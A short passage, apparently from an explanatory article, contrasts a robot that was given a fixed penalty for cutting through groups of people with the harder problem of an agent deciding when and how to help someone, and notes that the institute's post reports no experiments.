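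Huang's first-round robot didn't have to make such a judgment, because its designers had already decided that cutting through a group was bad and attached a fixed penalty to it. An agent that intervenes for someone's benefit would have to work out what that person needs and whether they want help, which is much harder to express as a penalty. The institute's post doesn't describe any experiments or results, so it is unclear how far the team got.
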